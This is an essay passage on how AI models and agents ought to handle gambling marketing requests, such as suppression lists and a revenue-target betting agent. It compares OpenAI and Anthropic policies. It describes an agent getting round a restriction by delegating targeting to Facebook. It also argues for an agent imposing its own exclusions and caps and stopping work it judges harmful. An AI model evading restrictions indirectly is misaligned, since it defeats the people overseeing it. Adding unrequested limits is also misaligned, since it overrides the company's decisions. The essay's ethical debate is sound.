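The model should help with the suppression list more or less unconditionally. The main danger is that the finished list could be misused. Anyone who can edit the code could delete one word and make the system market only to the people it was meant to exclude, and a careless employee could upload the list to Facebook as examples of good customers. The model could suggest storing a yes-or-no flag in the mailing system, without the reasons, and preventing marketing staff from exporting the names. Even if the company ignores this advice, its customers are probably better off with the list than without it.

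### An agent with a revenue target

The sixth request is an instruction to an agent to raise betting revenue by 10% this quarter, with no mention of risk. In an ordinary chat, the model would have little more information than that, but an agent can read the deposit records. If it tries different offers and repeats whatever works, it could recreate the night-time list even though nobody asked for one.

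OpenAI's rules only partly address this work. In 2025 OpenAI told its models to minimise side effects and to prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and "non-users". Its examples included spending money and deleting files, which are very different from a gambler's relapse.

The version that replaced it on 29 October 2026 comes closer. Minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. An agent with a revenue target and no guidance on people at risk is in that situation.

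The new version also lets users explicitly override the section on side effects, which nobody could override before (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A betting company could perhaps tell its agent to ignore side effects, although firmer rules on harm might still apply.

Refusing the whole task would be excessive. The agent could raise revenue by fixing failed payments or making the app faster, neither of which targets people at risk. Before it starts on promotions, it should ask which customers to exclude and how many offers each person may receive. If nobody answers, it should apply the self-exclusion list and a modest cap on offers, and report both. It should also withhold offers from a random group of customers, and pause the campaign if night-time deposits after losses grow faster among customers who receive offers than in that group.

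The company may object to all this. OpenAI compares a model to a conscientious employee, who can politely push back but respects the user's final decision. That seems right if the company raises the cap from one offer a month to four, and the agent can disagree and carry on. But the agent should stop if the company tells it to write to people who have self-excluded. It should raise its concerns with the company, not a regulator, because OpenAI does not want its models to act as enforcers of law or morality.

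Agents can also get round a restriction without quite breaking it. For example, an agent might leave people at risk out of its emails, then ask Facebook to find people likely to deposit, and Facebook may pick out the same people. Mowshowitz reports that under the new spec, models should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action, a rule that would fit this case well.

### Freedom, blindness and lawful trade

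Most adults who drink or bet do so without serious harm and do not need an AI model to look after them. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in RTM's case. This is a good reason for a model to write the beer slogan and not to refuse all casino work.

Freedom to bet is a poor argument for the night-time promotion, because a man who gets no free bet at 2am can still open the app and gamble. The company loses only its chance to pick the moment. A regular bettor who uses free bets sensibly and loses them because of a filter has a better complaint. The company could let him ask for them back, with a day's delay so that he does not have to decide in the middle of the night.

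The first premise also assumes that the model can foresee harm. It can do this without knowing who will be harmed, because anyone who writes to 10,000 lapsed gamblers should expect some of them to be trying to stop. A model that sees only column names still has reason for doubt, since the casino may already filter its mailing lists. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the general point that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, how people will use its work, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. If the model does not know whether a filter exists, it should ask.

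Models make mistakes about requests as well as about customers. A model that refused every request containing the word "casino" would turn away hotels, addiction charities, and researchers trying to run the experiments this field lacks. A customer wrongly left off a mailing list might miss a $20 offer, but a charity wrongly refused help could lose a week's work. A model should therefore need stronger evidence to refuse than to attach a condition, and very little to ask a question.

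A licence to trade does not oblige every supplier to help. This is a reply to the objection, raised against the third premise, that a software company should not overrule governments that licensed gambling and alcohol in full knowledge of the harm. Newspapers and copywriters turn down lawful work, and OpenAI keeps casino adverts out of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also had its models refuse some lawful persuasion because of how it was targeted. Under the 2025 spec, a model could write a speech supporting a candidate for a general audience, but not a letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A similar rule for gambling would let a model write a casino's general advert, but not target it at people when they are most vulnerable.

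The objection still has some force because the leading AI companies are so large. A freelance copywriter who refuses gambling work has no real effect on the industry, but if two or three AI companies refused all of it, they would in effect be making policy for an industry that elected governments have chosen to allow. Narrow refusals, with published reasons and a way to appeal, are much easier to defend.

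### Would refusing prevent any harm?

A serious objection to the second premise is that gambling companies can build most of these tools themselves, as DraftKings reportedly did, so a refusal might change only who writes the code. But if everyone asked to do harmful work reasoned that somebody else would do it anyway, nobody would be responsible. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the one about lawful trade, because a refusal hardly restricts a company's business if an in-house team can quickly replace the model.

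A better version compares refusing with helping on conditions. Suppose that when the model refuses, a share *r* of companies give up and the rest build the tool without safeguards. When it helps, all of them go ahead, but a share *k* keep the safeguards, which prevent a share *s* of the harm. Helping then leads to less harm if

k × s > r

If one company in ten would give up when refused, four in ten would keep the safeguards, and the safeguards halve the harm, then *k* × *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1, so helping is better. Nobody has measured these figures for gambling, and the real ones could easily make refusing better. The comparison helps explain why the uplift code and the night-time promotion deserve different answers. No safeguard makes much difference to the promotion, so *s* is close to zero, and refusing is better even if very few companies give up.

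Some people will reject any such weighing of harms, arguing that whoever supplies a tool is complicit in its use even if they prevent harm elsewhere. It is unclear whether an AI model can be complicit, but its maker is paid for the model's use and certainly can be.

This view is persuasive when the whole purpose of the request is harmful, but much less so for general-purpose code. The method that finds the customers a bonus influences most can also find those it harms most, if the outcome measured is harm instead of revenue. A safeguarding team could use it for that. If supplying code with both uses is complicity, then selling spreadsheet software to a casino would also be complicity.

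### Who should decide

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models different amounts of discretion. OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore wants its models to follow instructions within published limits, even when some people dislike the result.

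Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. According to a University of Oxford commentary, it sets some hard constraints and otherwise lists considerations for Claude to weigh. Claude would presumably have to weigh requests for gambling marketing. The constitution, as quoted by the legal affairs site Lawfare, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want "but won't violate safety codes that protect others". Lawfare adds that Claude can refuse instructions it finds unethical, including sufficiently unethical ones from Anthropic.

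The contractor comparison is useful because the people who get the casino's emails never take part in the conversation, just as a building's future occupants may never meet the builder. But builders follow safety codes that other people wrote. The codes for gambling promotions are thin, and the EU's AI Act doesn't list addiction among the vulnerabilities it covers, so Claude would have to set much of the standard itself. It might do this well for the night-time list but less consistently for the win-back email, where two wordings of the same request could get different answers.

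OpenAI's approach should be more predictable, but only if its rules settle the case. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the 2026 spec have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to make difficult decisions. Both companies could publish their intended answers to requests like these six. A casino would then know how the models are meant to respond before building anything, and researchers could test the models against those answers.

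The gambling company has far more information than the model or its maker. It holds the records, knows what each list is for, and can check who self-excluded after receiving a promotion. But it profits from not checking, so it should not make the final decision. An AI company could use the gambling company's knowledge by requiring it to declare, when it signs up, which people it excludes from promotions and how many offers it allows each person. A false declaration would breach the contract, and the AI company could close the account without having to guess anyone's intentions from a prompt.

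The law should set the minimum standard. A casino that adopts exclusions and caps will lose some revenue to rivals that don't, and an AI company that insists on them may lose the casino as a customer. Making them a licence condition for every company would remove most of that disadvantage. It would also cover casinos that avoid an AI company's rules by running a downloaded model on their own computers, because the condition would apply to the offers they send, whatever software chose the recipients.
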